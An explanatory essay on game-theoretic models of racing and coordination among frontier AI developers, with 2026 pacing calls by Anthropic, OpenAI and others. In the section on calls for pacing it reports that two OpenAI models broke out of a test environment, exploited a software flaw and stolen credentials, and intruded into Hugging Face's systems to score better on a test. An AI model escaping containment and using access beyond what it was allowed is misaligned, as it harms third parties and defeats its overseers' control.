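# Coordinating AI Development Among Parties With Competing Goals

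## Who are the parties, and what would it mean for them to coordinate?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies compete to train these models, which affect many people who have no say in how the companies work. Coordinating AI development means bringing all these parties under a common arrangement that covers how fast to build stronger models, what to test before a release, and which dangers to report and to whom. Governments and companies have made several attempts, and in early December 2026 six US companies had just accepted dates for carrying out a voluntary accord with the White House. Such an arrangement can last only if the parties continue to prefer it to the alternatives or if someone can make them keep it.

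### The parties and their aims

Developers, or labs, are the companies that train frontier AI. They want revenue and, for the most part, they want to be ahead of one another. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists what a company can gain by arriving first: customers who find it hard to switch, early access to scarce hardware, data and researchers, and a larger market share for as long as it can keep its methods secret. A company also has reasons to be careful, since a faulty product loses it customers, damages its reputation and may bring lawsuits or new regulation. A developer affects its rivals mostly through its speed. If it cuts testing to release sooner, its rivals can expect to place lower in the order of release, and each then has less reason to keep up its own testing. The strength of this pressure depends on how much being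 first is worth, which is less certain than talk of a race suggests. Latecomers can build on the leader's research and enter a market they understand better, and some economists think this often outweighs a head start.

Investors want a return on very large sums, and they act by supplying or withholding money. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2026) uses OpenAI as an illustration. It began as a non-profit, became a "capped-profit" company in 2019 and later a public benefit corporation to remove limits on its fundraising. This is only one case, but a developer probably could not stay at the frontier for long on terms that investors refuse.

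Users range from individuals to public institutions. They want systems that are capable, cheap and reliable. They can put pressure on developers by paying less for a bad product or by leaving it, but only if they can tell which products are bad. As Askell and colleagues observe, a buyer can't inspect a complex neural network, just as an airline passenger can't inspect flight software. The people at risk are also often not the users. When a court buys software to predict who will reoffend, for example, a bias in the software harms the accused.

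Employees want good pay, and many also care how the systems they build affect other people. Developers compete for people with scarce skills, so employees have some influence when they threaten to leave. They can also speak out together. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) cites a July 2026 statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies on pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier development so that safety work and institutions can keep up.

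Regulators want to prevent harm to the public without driving the industry away. They can fine companies that skimp on safety or remove the option of skimping altogether. But developers hold most of the relevant information, and a regulator who misjudges the risk will be too strict or too lax. A company that dislikes the rules can also move to another country.

States employ the regulators, and they also compete with each other for security and prosperity. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, describe overlapping races among states, among firms and among researchers. They note that successive US administrations have used export controls and investment restrictions to promote American innovation and to keep key technology from rivals. Interests within a state can also conflict. A governing party facing an election may act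 against the country's long-run interest, and Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that their model leaves this out.

These aims conflict most plainly over timing. An extra month of testing lowers the risk to the public but shortens the developer's lead by a month, and the state may side with the developer if it fears that a foreign rival will use the delay. The aims also conflict over information, because a regulator needs to see how a model works and where it fails, while the developer's advantage may depend on keeping that information from rivals. Dasdan cites Chesterman's observation that the parties best able to regulate AI are the least inclined to do it, while those who most want regulation have the least power to bring it about.

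### What makes an arrangement stable

An equilibrium, or Nash equilibrium in game theory, is a situation in which no party gains by changing only its own behaviour. An agreement is self-enforcing if each party prefers to keep it without an outside authority compelling it to, which makes the agreement an equilibrium that the parties have reached. But parties may also remain in an equilibrium that leaves all of them worse off than they could be, because none can improve matters by acting alone.

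The definition also considers only one party moving at a time and assumes that the parties and their rewards are fixed. This seems too weak a test for AI development, where new companies arrive and a technical discovery can change the value of a lead overnight. To count as stable here, an arrangement should also survive a new entrant or a shock. The games below show how an arrangement can meet the definition without meeting this further requirement.

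### Two games about restraint

In this example, two developers each choose between restraint and racing. Racing means developing capabilities as fast as possible, whatever the state of safety work. In each cell of the tables, the first number is Developer One's payoff and the second is Developer Two's. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

In the prisoner's dilemma the payoffs are as follows.

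| | Two restrains | Two races |
|---|---|---|
| One restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| One races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Two shows restraint, One gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraint. If Two races, One gets 2 by racing and 1 by restraint. One should therefore race in either case, and by the same reasoning so should Two. The only equilibrium is for both to race and get 2, although both would prefer mutual restraint, which gives each of them 3. Promises do not help, because a developer that believes its rival's promise still does better by racing. A remedy has to change the payoffs, and here any penalty on racing greater than 1 is enough. With a penalty of 1.5, a lone racer gets 2.5 instead of 4, and each developer in a mutual race gets 0.5 instead of 2, so restraint is the better choice whatever the rival does.

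Repetition can change the payoffs without any outside penalty. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) uses these same four numbers and supposes that after every round there is a 60 percent chance of another. If both players restrain until the other races, and then race in every later round, each can expect a total of 7.5. A player who races from the start against such a partner gets 4 in the first round and 2 in each later one, for an expected total of 7. Two permanent racers can expect 5 each, and a conditional restrainer who meets a permanent racer can expect only 4. Restraint is now the best reply to a partner who restrains conditionally, while racing is still the best reply to a racer, so the dilemma has become a different game in which each player's choice depends on whether they trust the other to restrain.

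That game is the stag hunt, named after a story in Rousseau in which hunters can catch a deer if they all keep to their posts, but any one of them can leave and catch a hare alone.

| | Two restrains | Two races |
|---|---|---|
| One restrains | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| One races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Two restrains, One now does better by restraining (4) than by racing (3). If Two races, One does better by racing (2) than by restraining (1). The game has two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing, and both developers prefer mutual restraint. Each needs assurance that the other will restrain, but neither needs a penalty to keep restraining.

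To calculate how much assurance One needs, we can use a formula from Askell and colleagues that compares the expected value of cooperating with that of defecting. Let *p* be the probability One gives to Two's restraint. For One, restraint is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so restraint is better when *p* is above one half. If a party that restrains itself alone gets 0 instead of 1, the threshold rises to two thirds. Reducing the loss from misplaced trust therefore helps, and so does verification, in which someone other than the party concerned checks that it is keeping its commitment.

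A new entrant makes coordination harder. Suppose one racer is enough to cancel the benefit of everyone else's restraint, the payoffs stay as in the table, and rivals decide independently. With one rival, restraint makes sense if that rival is more than 50 percent likely to show restraint. With two rivals, each must be more than 71 percent likely to do so, and with five, more than 87 percent. Hume similarly observed that two neighbours can easily agree to drain a meadow, but a thousand can hardly do so at all. A shock can be worse than a new entrant. If a discovery raises the lone racer's payoff from 3 to 5, the table becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual restraint is no longer an equilibrium, however much the parties trust each other.

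Skyrms reports that in models where players adapt to one another, occasional random mistakes lead a population to spend almost all its time hunting hare in the long run. More hopefully, he also finds that stag hunters prosper if they can learn whom to deal with and find one another quickly. I doubt this second result carries over to frontier AI, because developers who agree to restrain themselves are still exposed to the dangers created by one who does not.

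### Which game describes the AI race?

The kind of coordination problem the parties face depends on how the benefit of winning compares with the danger of hurrying. Abraham and colleagues model two countries racing towards artificial general intelligence, AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Let *A* be the value of getting there first and *B* the value of getting there second. If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If one accelerates alone, the cautious one's chance falls to *x*. If either country accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the added risk of catastrophe. A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. With *A* at 10, *B* at 2 and *x* at one quarter, the gain is 2. If *c* is below 2, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is above 2,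 they are in a coordination game like the stag hunt, where mutual caution is an equilibrium as well as mutual acceleration.

Other writers argue more directly that the race is a stag hunt. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is dangerous enough to make it a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. The essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* (2026) gives a threshold for the change in the game. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium once the chance of disaster passes 10 percent.

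Both arguments give the two sides the same payoffs, which leaves out a case that Roussel and colleagues find when they let one state lead. In part of their model, the leader prefers to pause because it is likely to win anyway and fears a catastrophe, while the state behind prefers to race because the leader's pause is its chance to overtake. Assurance cannot solve this, because the laggard would race even if it trusted the leader completely.

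Nobody has measured the quantities in these models, and governments and companies act on their own estimates of them. Two developers in the same negotiation may therefore see it differently, one as a stag hunt and the other as a prisoner's dilemma. It seems unwise to rely only on assurances that others will cooperate, or to assume that only force will work.

### Choosing a common rule

Some disagreements are about which standard to share rather than whether to show restraint. Suppose two developers both want a single safety test that customers and regulators everywhere will accept, but each prefers a test close to what it already does. If they adopt different tests, neither test gains acceptance.

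| | Two adopts rule A | Two adopts rule B |
|---|---|---|
| One adopts rule A | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| One adopts rule B | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Both matching cells are equilibria. If Two expects One to use rule A, Two gets 2 by following and 0 by holding out, so it follows even though it prefers rule B. Roussel and colleagues explain the idea with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. The developers can coordinate without sharing a goal or wishing each other well, as long as each prefers sharing either rule to sharing none.

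They lack a way to choose between the rules. In a third equilibrium, each picks its own favourite with probability three fifths, but they match only 48 percent of the time and get an average of 1.2 each, less than the 2 that either would get under the rule it likes less. A coin toss that both can see, and that each expects the other to follow, gives each an average of 2.5. Custom would also work, as would a standards organisation that each expects the other to heed. Nobody needs to enforce the chosen rule afterwards, because a party that breaks it alone loses 2 or 3.

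The choice of rule still favors one party over the other. If One can credibly announce rule A first, Two's best reply is to accept it and take the smaller share. Krasner (1991), in *Global Communications and National Power*, found something similar in international communications, where states wanted common rules but disagreed about which ones, and the distribution of national power determined the outcome. An arrangement can therefore be both stable and unfair, and its stability isn't evidence that the disadvantaged side approves of it.

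### Norms, bargains and a coordinating body

The parties could try to reach an arrangement through norms. A norm is a rule that people follow because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of breaches. Norms suit the stag hunt and the common-rule game well, since a party that expects others to comply already has a reason to comply. In the prisoner's dilemma above, disapproval would have to outweigh the 1 point a racer gains, which is hard to achieve when the prize is large.

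Rivals can instead bargain over explicit terms and respond to a breach by ending their own restraint. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that states that want to cooperate must usually first agree on one of several possible deals, which they rank differently, and then hold each other to it. AI developers negotiating a slowdown would probably face the same problems. They would first argue over whose tests to use and how long to wait, as in the common-rule game, and after they agreed, each might be tempted to race. A party with a better fallback (what it gets if there is no agreement) can hold out longer over terms.

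A coordinating body is an organisation that sets, monitors or enforces common rules for parties with different aims. In principle it could provide what each game lacks by choosing the rule, checking compliance and fining those who race. But someone has to give it those powers, and parties who disagree about whether to adopt rule A or rule B will also disagree about who should run the body that makes the choice.

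## Why do developers race when many of them say they want to slow down?

In 2026 the heads of several leading developers said publicly that frontier AI was advancing too fast, while their companies kept releasing stronger models. One explanation is that these executives did not mean what they said. Another is that each company wants to slow down only if its rivals do too, and has no way to be sure that they will. If so, a way to check on each other might be enough to get them to slow down, whereas insincere companies would have to be forced.

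### The calls for pacing

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published *When AI builds itself*, a report on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but that AI was already speeding up the company's work. As of May, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. A typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

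Anthropic thought a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing" but warned that if one company stopped alone, its rivals would race ahead, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026). *What's Happening Now* quotes Anthropic as saying that one lab could pause immediately, but that this would mainly change which company was in front. Anthropic therefore offered to slow down or pause only if other frontier labs did so in a way that outsiders could verify, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Wants a Global AI Pause If Everyone Else Does*.

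On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models found an unknown software flaw that gave them internet access, then used stolen credentials and further flaws to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were trying to do better on a test of their cybersecurity skills. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause its model training.

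The break-in gave people who wanted a slowdown an actual event to point to. Before that, they had mostly relied on forecasts. It also seems to have influenced Altman, whom Axios calls a leading proponent of acceleration. He said afterwards that developers might have to pace their work to give society time to prepare. But the break-in was probably not the only cause of the change in mood. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Nolan that a lot of things had contributed to a general unease felt by many people in the field.

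A week later, employees of competing developers published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI ...". One version lists 1,171 signatories. Nolan reported more than 1,200 on 29 July, and the number kept growing. Signatories included Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

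The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause but wanted the option of one later. John Schulman, chief scientist at the developer Thinking Machines, signed for a different reason. He thought the statement would help create common knowledge that coordination might be necessary, meaning that each developer would know that the others saw the need, and that the others knew it did too. In a stag hunt, where each party restrains itself only if it expects the others to, such knowledge is useful even if nobody changes their behavior immediately.

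In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and argued that developers should slow down now, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the break-in. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents, no better behaved but more capable, could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He rejected the idea that the break-in was one company's failure, since similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

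Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe and outsiders to confirm that they had, but he did not propose halting training.

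Rivals responded quickly. *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Musk, who runs xAI, agreed with the essay, and that Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit independent evaluators on the same terms. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thought the details needed refining but that the "direction is correct", according to *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (Hindustan Times, 2026). Altman's post committed OpenAI to evaluators but not to any limit on speed. Shortly before, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, which it presented as a "generational leap".

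### How a race lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which every team wants a safe result but still cuts its precautions. Each team has a capability *c*, meaning how fast it can build AI, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI.

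The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI does not, a disaster hits every team equally. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* "enmity". When *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. A company that would lose a lot of money by coming second can have a high *e* without hating its rivals.

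Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and let the gap be the leader's capability minus the runner-up's. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win only by setting its own safety slightly below *s* − gap, which gives it a payoff of about *s* − gap. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up is indifferent between the two when

*s* − gap = (1 − *e*)*s*, which gives *s* = gap/*e*.

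If the leader is any safer than this, the runner-up prefers to cut its precautions and overtake. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be while still winning, so it stops at that level, or at complete safety if the gap is large enough:

*s* = min(1, gap/*e*).

With a gap of 0.2 and *e* at 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, so there is a 60 percent chance of disaster. The leader can't do better because, if it tried 0.6, the runner-up could win with a safety of just under 0.4, and would prefer this to the 0.3 it would get by losing. If *e* rises to 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent, even though neither team has become less skilled.

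Extra teams make matters worse here because they shrink the gap between first and second place. If teams' capabilities are random and spread evenly over a range, that gap averages one third of the range with two teams and one sixth with five.

Surprisingly, the danger can also grow when teams know more. The table gives the chance of disaster when *e* is 0.5 and the range of capabilities is 1, so the largest possible difference in capability counts as much as the difference between complete safety and none. The percentages follow from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

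| Whose capability each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing about any team's capability, including its own, has to choose one safety level for all situations. Cutting precautions hurts it only if it wins. With two teams, it expects to win half the time, which in this example is just enough to deter any cut. With five teams, it expects to win only one time in five, so it takes more risk. A team that knows its own capability can tell when it is weak, and a weak team has little chance of winning unless it cuts precautions. When everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts precautions if the runner-up is close behind.

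In this model, it is never more dangerous for teams to know no one's capability, including their own, than to know only their own or everyone's. Which of those other two cases is more dangerous can change. In the table, teams are safer when they know everyone's capability than when they know only their own. When *e* is 1, the two cases are equally dangerous, and if skill also matters more, knowing everyone's capability becomes more dangerous.

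Adding teams can also make disaster less likely. In one case, teams know only their own capability and the range of capabilities is 5 instead of 1, so cutting corners helps a team little compared with skill. The chance of disaster then falls from 3 percent with two teams to about 1.3 percent with five, because only weak teams take risks and five teams are unlikely to all be weak.

These results do not by themselves count against Amodei's evaluators, because the dangerous knowledge in the model is about capability and the evaluators would mainly check precautions. But the results do suggest that the evaluators should be careful about what they pass on, since a developer that learns its rival is just behind has a motive to hurry.

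Another remedy is to reduce *e*. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the same model to study a pledge by every company to give away part of any enormous profits. The pledge makes losing the race less bad, so the other companies put less pressure on the leader. Suppose the winner gives away half, and each company values a dollar given to good causes half as much as a dollar it keeps. If *e* was 1 before the pledge, it falls to two thirds. With a gap of 0.2, the leader's safety then rises from 0.2 to 0.3.

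The model has a single finish line, but AI development may not have one. Askell and colleagues suggest that it may be a perpetual race in which companies try to stay ahead rather than reach a final goal. Companies would still feel pressure to hurry, especially when the gap between them is small, but they would also have time to respond to each other's choices, which a single-round model leaves out. The exact percentages therefore mean little. The more robust finding is that a close race with a large penalty for coming second can produce low safety even when nobody wants it.

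### What investors add

Developers now stand to lose a great deal by coming second. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was worth almost $1 trillion and was preparing to list its shares when it called for a pause in June. Researchers at Fudan University noted that the call came days after the company had reportedly filed confidentially for the listing. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that by September Anthropic had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was describing a total addressable market of $30 trillion. A total addressable market is all the revenue a company could in principle compete for, so the figure reflects Anthropic's ambition and is not a forecast.

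The industry is also spending heavily on AI infrastructure, which Axios calls the most expensive infrastructure bet in history. This makes waiting expensive, because a company must pay for its data centres whether or not it has a new model to sell, and its share price probably assumes years of fast growth. If it pauses alone, customers and investors can move to a rival that has not paused. In the race model, this amounts to a higher *e*, which lowers the leader's safety even if its managers are as worried as they say.

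It is less clear that investors would oppose a slowdown by every developer. An investor who owns shares in several developers loses little when one overtakes another, but could lose a great deal in a disaster. Axios reports that roughly 40 percent of the stock market is now tied to expectations about AI, and that a record one third of US wealth depends on those shares. But this also means that many people would lose money if the industry grew more slowly than the market expects. Investors might therefore prefer a joint slowdown to one by a single developer, but still prefer no slowdown to either.

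Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that Anthropic's listing shows it comes second to his commercial ambitions. Amodei would presumably reply that the two go together. He writes that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. He also writes that Anthropic wants to show that a careful company can succeed commercially, so that others compete on safety too. This is a coherent reason to race while wishing that everyone would slow down, but any developer that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can give the same reason, and they cannot all be right about being more careful.

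Some employees no longer accept the argument. The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, saying that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed about the danger and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe.

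### Is this a prisoner's dilemma?

The usual explanation is that developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Axios writes that everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but any lab or country that slows down alone risks defeat. That description is accurate, but it fits a stag hunt just as well, since slowing down alone is the worst outcome in both games. To tell which game a developer is in, we need to know whether it would still race if it were certain that its rivals had slowed down.

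Anthropic has offered to pause if others verifiably do. If the offer is sincere, Anthropic is not in a prisoner's dilemma, at least by its own view of the payoffs. But the offer is weak evidence of this, because Anthropic gives up nothing until others verifiably pause, and a company that intended to cheat would make the same offer.

The argument that the race is a stag hunt does not depend on such promises. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* models two sides that each choose whether to build superintelligence, and whoever builds it may lose control of it. Let winning be worth 1, losing −1 and disaster −9, with 0 for both sides if neither builds. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. One side's payoffs depend on the chance of disaster as follows.

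| | 5% chance of disaster | 20% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 |
| It builds alone | 0.5 | −1 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| Only the rival builds | −1.4 | −2.6 |

At 5 percent, building alone is better than mutual restraint, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20 percent, building alone is worse than mutual restraint, but a developer still does better by building if its rival builds, so the game is a stag hunt. At the 10 percent threshold given earlier, the expected gain from building alone is zero. Amodei and Musk have both given probabilities of 10 percent or more, so on these payoffs each should be willing to stop if the other does.

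Fear of losing to a rival does not change the threshold, because a developer cannot lose the race to a rival that holds back. It does affect how much trust each side needs. With a 20 percent chance of disaster, restraint is the better choice if the rival is more than 44 percent likely to restrain itself. If losing is twice as bad, the figure rises to 55 percent.

One objection is that the two sides may disagree about the risk. A developer might believe that its own system would have a 5 percent chance of causing disaster and its rival's a 20 percent chance. It would then want to build even if the rival stopped, and the rival might reason the same way. If each side trusts its own caution more than the other's, the stag hunt can turn back into a prisoner's dilemma.

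Another objection is that developers usually decide whether to test for another month, rather than making a single choice between building and not building, and each decision changes the risk only slightly. If a month's lead is worth 1 percent of the value of winning, and disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, then hurrying is worthwhile unless it raises the chance of disaster by more than about 0.11 percentage points.

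In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, two equally capable teams that both choose complete safety each win half the time and, with *e* at 0.5, expect a payoff of 0.75. If one team lowers its safety to 0.99, it is certain to win and its expected payoff rises to 0.99. Its rival then has a reason to go slightly lower, and the process stops only when neither team takes any precautions and both get 0. Full safety is therefore not an equilibrium, even though a disaster gives both teams the lowest possible payoff.

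The stag hunt argument also assumes that the developer would suffer from the disaster. That is plausible for extinction, but much less so for the damage Amodei expects from hijacked computers. He estimates that this damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, but it would fall largely on other people, so the developer would have less reason to avoid it.

The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma probably describe different decisions. The stag hunt fits the choice of whether to build a system that its makers think might well kill everyone. Ordinary competition over release dates and testing, which accounts for most of developers' decisions, looks more like a prisoner's dilemma. Assurance that rivals will also hold back might be enough to stop the most dangerous projects, but developers would keep shortening tests unless they were penalized for it.

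### Could a few leaders simply agree?

Some people think this theory makes the problem look harder than it is. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, notes that the people racing while warning of a huge danger include Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei. She asks what stops them from talking and agreeing to pause together. They are rich, powerful and clever, and she thinks they could probably get others to cooperate and work out how to police a deal. They would also need China's leader to agree, but she sees no reason to assume he can't be persuaded.

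She wrote this in April. By mid-September all four had publicly backed pacing, with the other three responding to Amodei within a day or two. This supports her view that unwillingness to talk was less of an obstacle than many people supposed.

Her critics can point out that the four do not control the whole field. A deal among them might fail if one or two others used it to catch up. On the day the employees published their statement, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued that giving everyone access to "personal superintelligence" would guard against control by a few companies and governments, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Meta's chief scientist signed the statement, so even one company may not have a single position. Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported independent evaluators but also wanted to accelerate the spread of AI's benefits, according to White's *AI leaders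 support call to slow pace of frontier development*.

Governments can also refuse to pause. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that America could not pause because China would not. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

None of this refutes Grace, who was asking people to name the difficulties instead of assuming they can't be overcome. But her post does not discuss the terms of a deal, which may be the source of the difficulty. The four leaders agree that progress should be slower, but they have not said how much slower, who would measure it, or what would happen to a company that was behind when the limit took effect.

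### Would a slowdown serve the companies already in front?

If every developer slows down equally, the leader keeps its lead, which makes some observers suspicious of calls for pacing. Karpf argues that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, which he thinks is winning the race, and that Anthropic would revise them if they got in its way. Mathematician Noah Giansiracusa also doubted the company's call in June. "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down," he says in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Under Amodei's proposals, the government would require other companies to adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, and newcomers might find the tests harder to pay for than established companies would.

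A proposal can benefit the company that makes it and still reduce the risk. Karpf himself thinks the present race is likely to lead to the worst outcomes. He objects to letting the industry set its own pace, and would rather see the government enforce the rules and hold companies liable for harm. OpenAI's support is also hard to explain if the plan serves only Anthropic, since a company that is behind has no obvious interest in preserving the current ranking. But OpenAI may still expect to gain over smaller competitors, so its support doesn't settle whether the plan is self-serving.

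Companies' actions when a rule would work against their interests are better evidence than their statements. Axios reports that Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Anthropic's conduct has been mixed. White notes that it decided not to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to the UK AI Security Institute for testing, around the time Amodei was calling for more outside evaluation. But it promised to admit embedded evaluators before any rival had agreed to do so.

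Anthropic decides how binding that promise is. Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR, the evaluation group Amodei names as an example. But Amodei also wants governments to require embedded evaluators at other frontier companies, and a law that applied to the whole industry would presumably stop Anthropic from removing its own evaluators.

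## When can rival developers restrain one another without a regulator?

Where no law sets the pace, a developer can influence a rival only by making its own speed depend on what the rival does. It can go slowly as long as the rival does, and threaten to race if the rival speeds up. In two papers from 2026, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh find that self-interested companies can restrain each other this way if disaster threatens their own profits seriously enough and if each can see fairly quickly what the other is doing. Another model suggests that no amount of danger slows a race. The disagreement comes mostly from different assumptions about what a rival will do if a company waits.

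### Developers that choose their own speed

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, published in September, models two developers that each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), which they can change at any time. A year at full speed adds one unit of capability. The frontier is the capability of whichever developer is ahead.

The safety threshold, which measures progress in safety work, rises at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below this threshold. Once the frontier passes it, a disaster can strike at any moment, and the danger may grow as the frontier moves further ahead. During a pause, existing models remain dangerous until the threshold catches up with the frontier. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits, which is the only harm they take into account.

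Before any disaster, a company's profit is exp(α*A* − β*B*), where *A* is its own capability, *B* is its rival's, and α and β are the rates at which *A* raises profit and *B* lowers it. Because α is larger than β, both companies earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at a yearly rate *r*.

Suppose the danger above the threshold is a constant λ per year, and both companies start exactly at the threshold. Let *r* be 0.15, α − β be 0.10 and *g* be 0.5. If both companies pace themselves, they advance at half speed, stay out of danger and see their profits grow by 0.05 a year. Each company is then worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05), or 10 times its current yearly profit. If both race, profits grow by 0.10 a year, but the danger makes future profits less likely to arrive. Each company is then worth

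1/(0.15 − 0.10 + λ) = 1/(0.05 + λ).

Joint pacing is therefore better for both companies once λ exceeds 0.05, roughly a 5 percent chance of disaster per year. Either company might still abandon it, as in a prisoner's dilemma, where both players defect even though mutual restraint would leave both better off. To find the equilibria, we need to know what each company can gain by changing only its own behavior.

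### Racing, pacing or both

A company that slows from full speed to *g* gives up 1 − *g* units of capability a year. If it slows alone, its profit growth falls by (1 − *g*)α. If its rival slows too, the company regains β for each unit the rival gives up, so its profit growth falls by only (1 − *g*)(α − β). These two losses are the cutoffs between the paper's three regions. Below the lower cutoff, racing is an equilibrium but permanent joint pacing is not. Between the cutoffs, both are equilibria. Above the upper cutoff, the pacing strategy is an equilibrium but always racing is not.

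The table applies this to the example, with α at 0.20 and β at 0.10, so the cutoffs are 0.05 and 0.10.

| Danger per year (λ) | Value of joint pacing | Value of joint racing | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 10 | 11.1 | Racing only |
| 0.08 | 10 | 7.7 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.12 | 10 | 5.9 | Pacing only |

These are Markov perfect equilibria, meaning that each company bases its speed only on current capabilities and the safety threshold, and its strategy is a best reply from every possible starting point. When the danger varies, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard", the constant level of danger that would give racing from the threshold the same value.

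In the first row, both companies are worth more when both race, even though a disaster is certain to come eventually if they never stop, so their racing is not a failure to coordinate. Trust between them would not help the public, because the companies do not count the public's losses. In the middle row, both companies prefer pacing but neither can bring it about alone, as in a stag hunt. In the last row, a company with a small lead would rather stay at the threshold for a while than race, even if its rival never slows down.

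Under the pacing strategy, a company that is behind races until it catches up. The leader may race a little further, but if safety is close enough, it then waits for its rival. Once they are level at the threshold, both advance at speed *g*. The leader gives up its advantage so that the two can continue safely together. If its rival were going to race regardless, waiting would usually be a mistake. In one of the paper's examples, from the region where both equilibria exist, a leader that slows down until such a rival catches up gets 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 from racing immediately.

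Companies can also support pacing by threatening to race forever if any company departs from it, as Skyrms's conditional restrainers do. If the danger never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat works exactly when each company prefers permanent pacing to permanent racing at every level of capability they will reach. The threat is credible because a company's best reply to a rival that races is to race too. But it leaves no room for forgiveness, so a false alarm about a rival could start the race it was meant to prevent.

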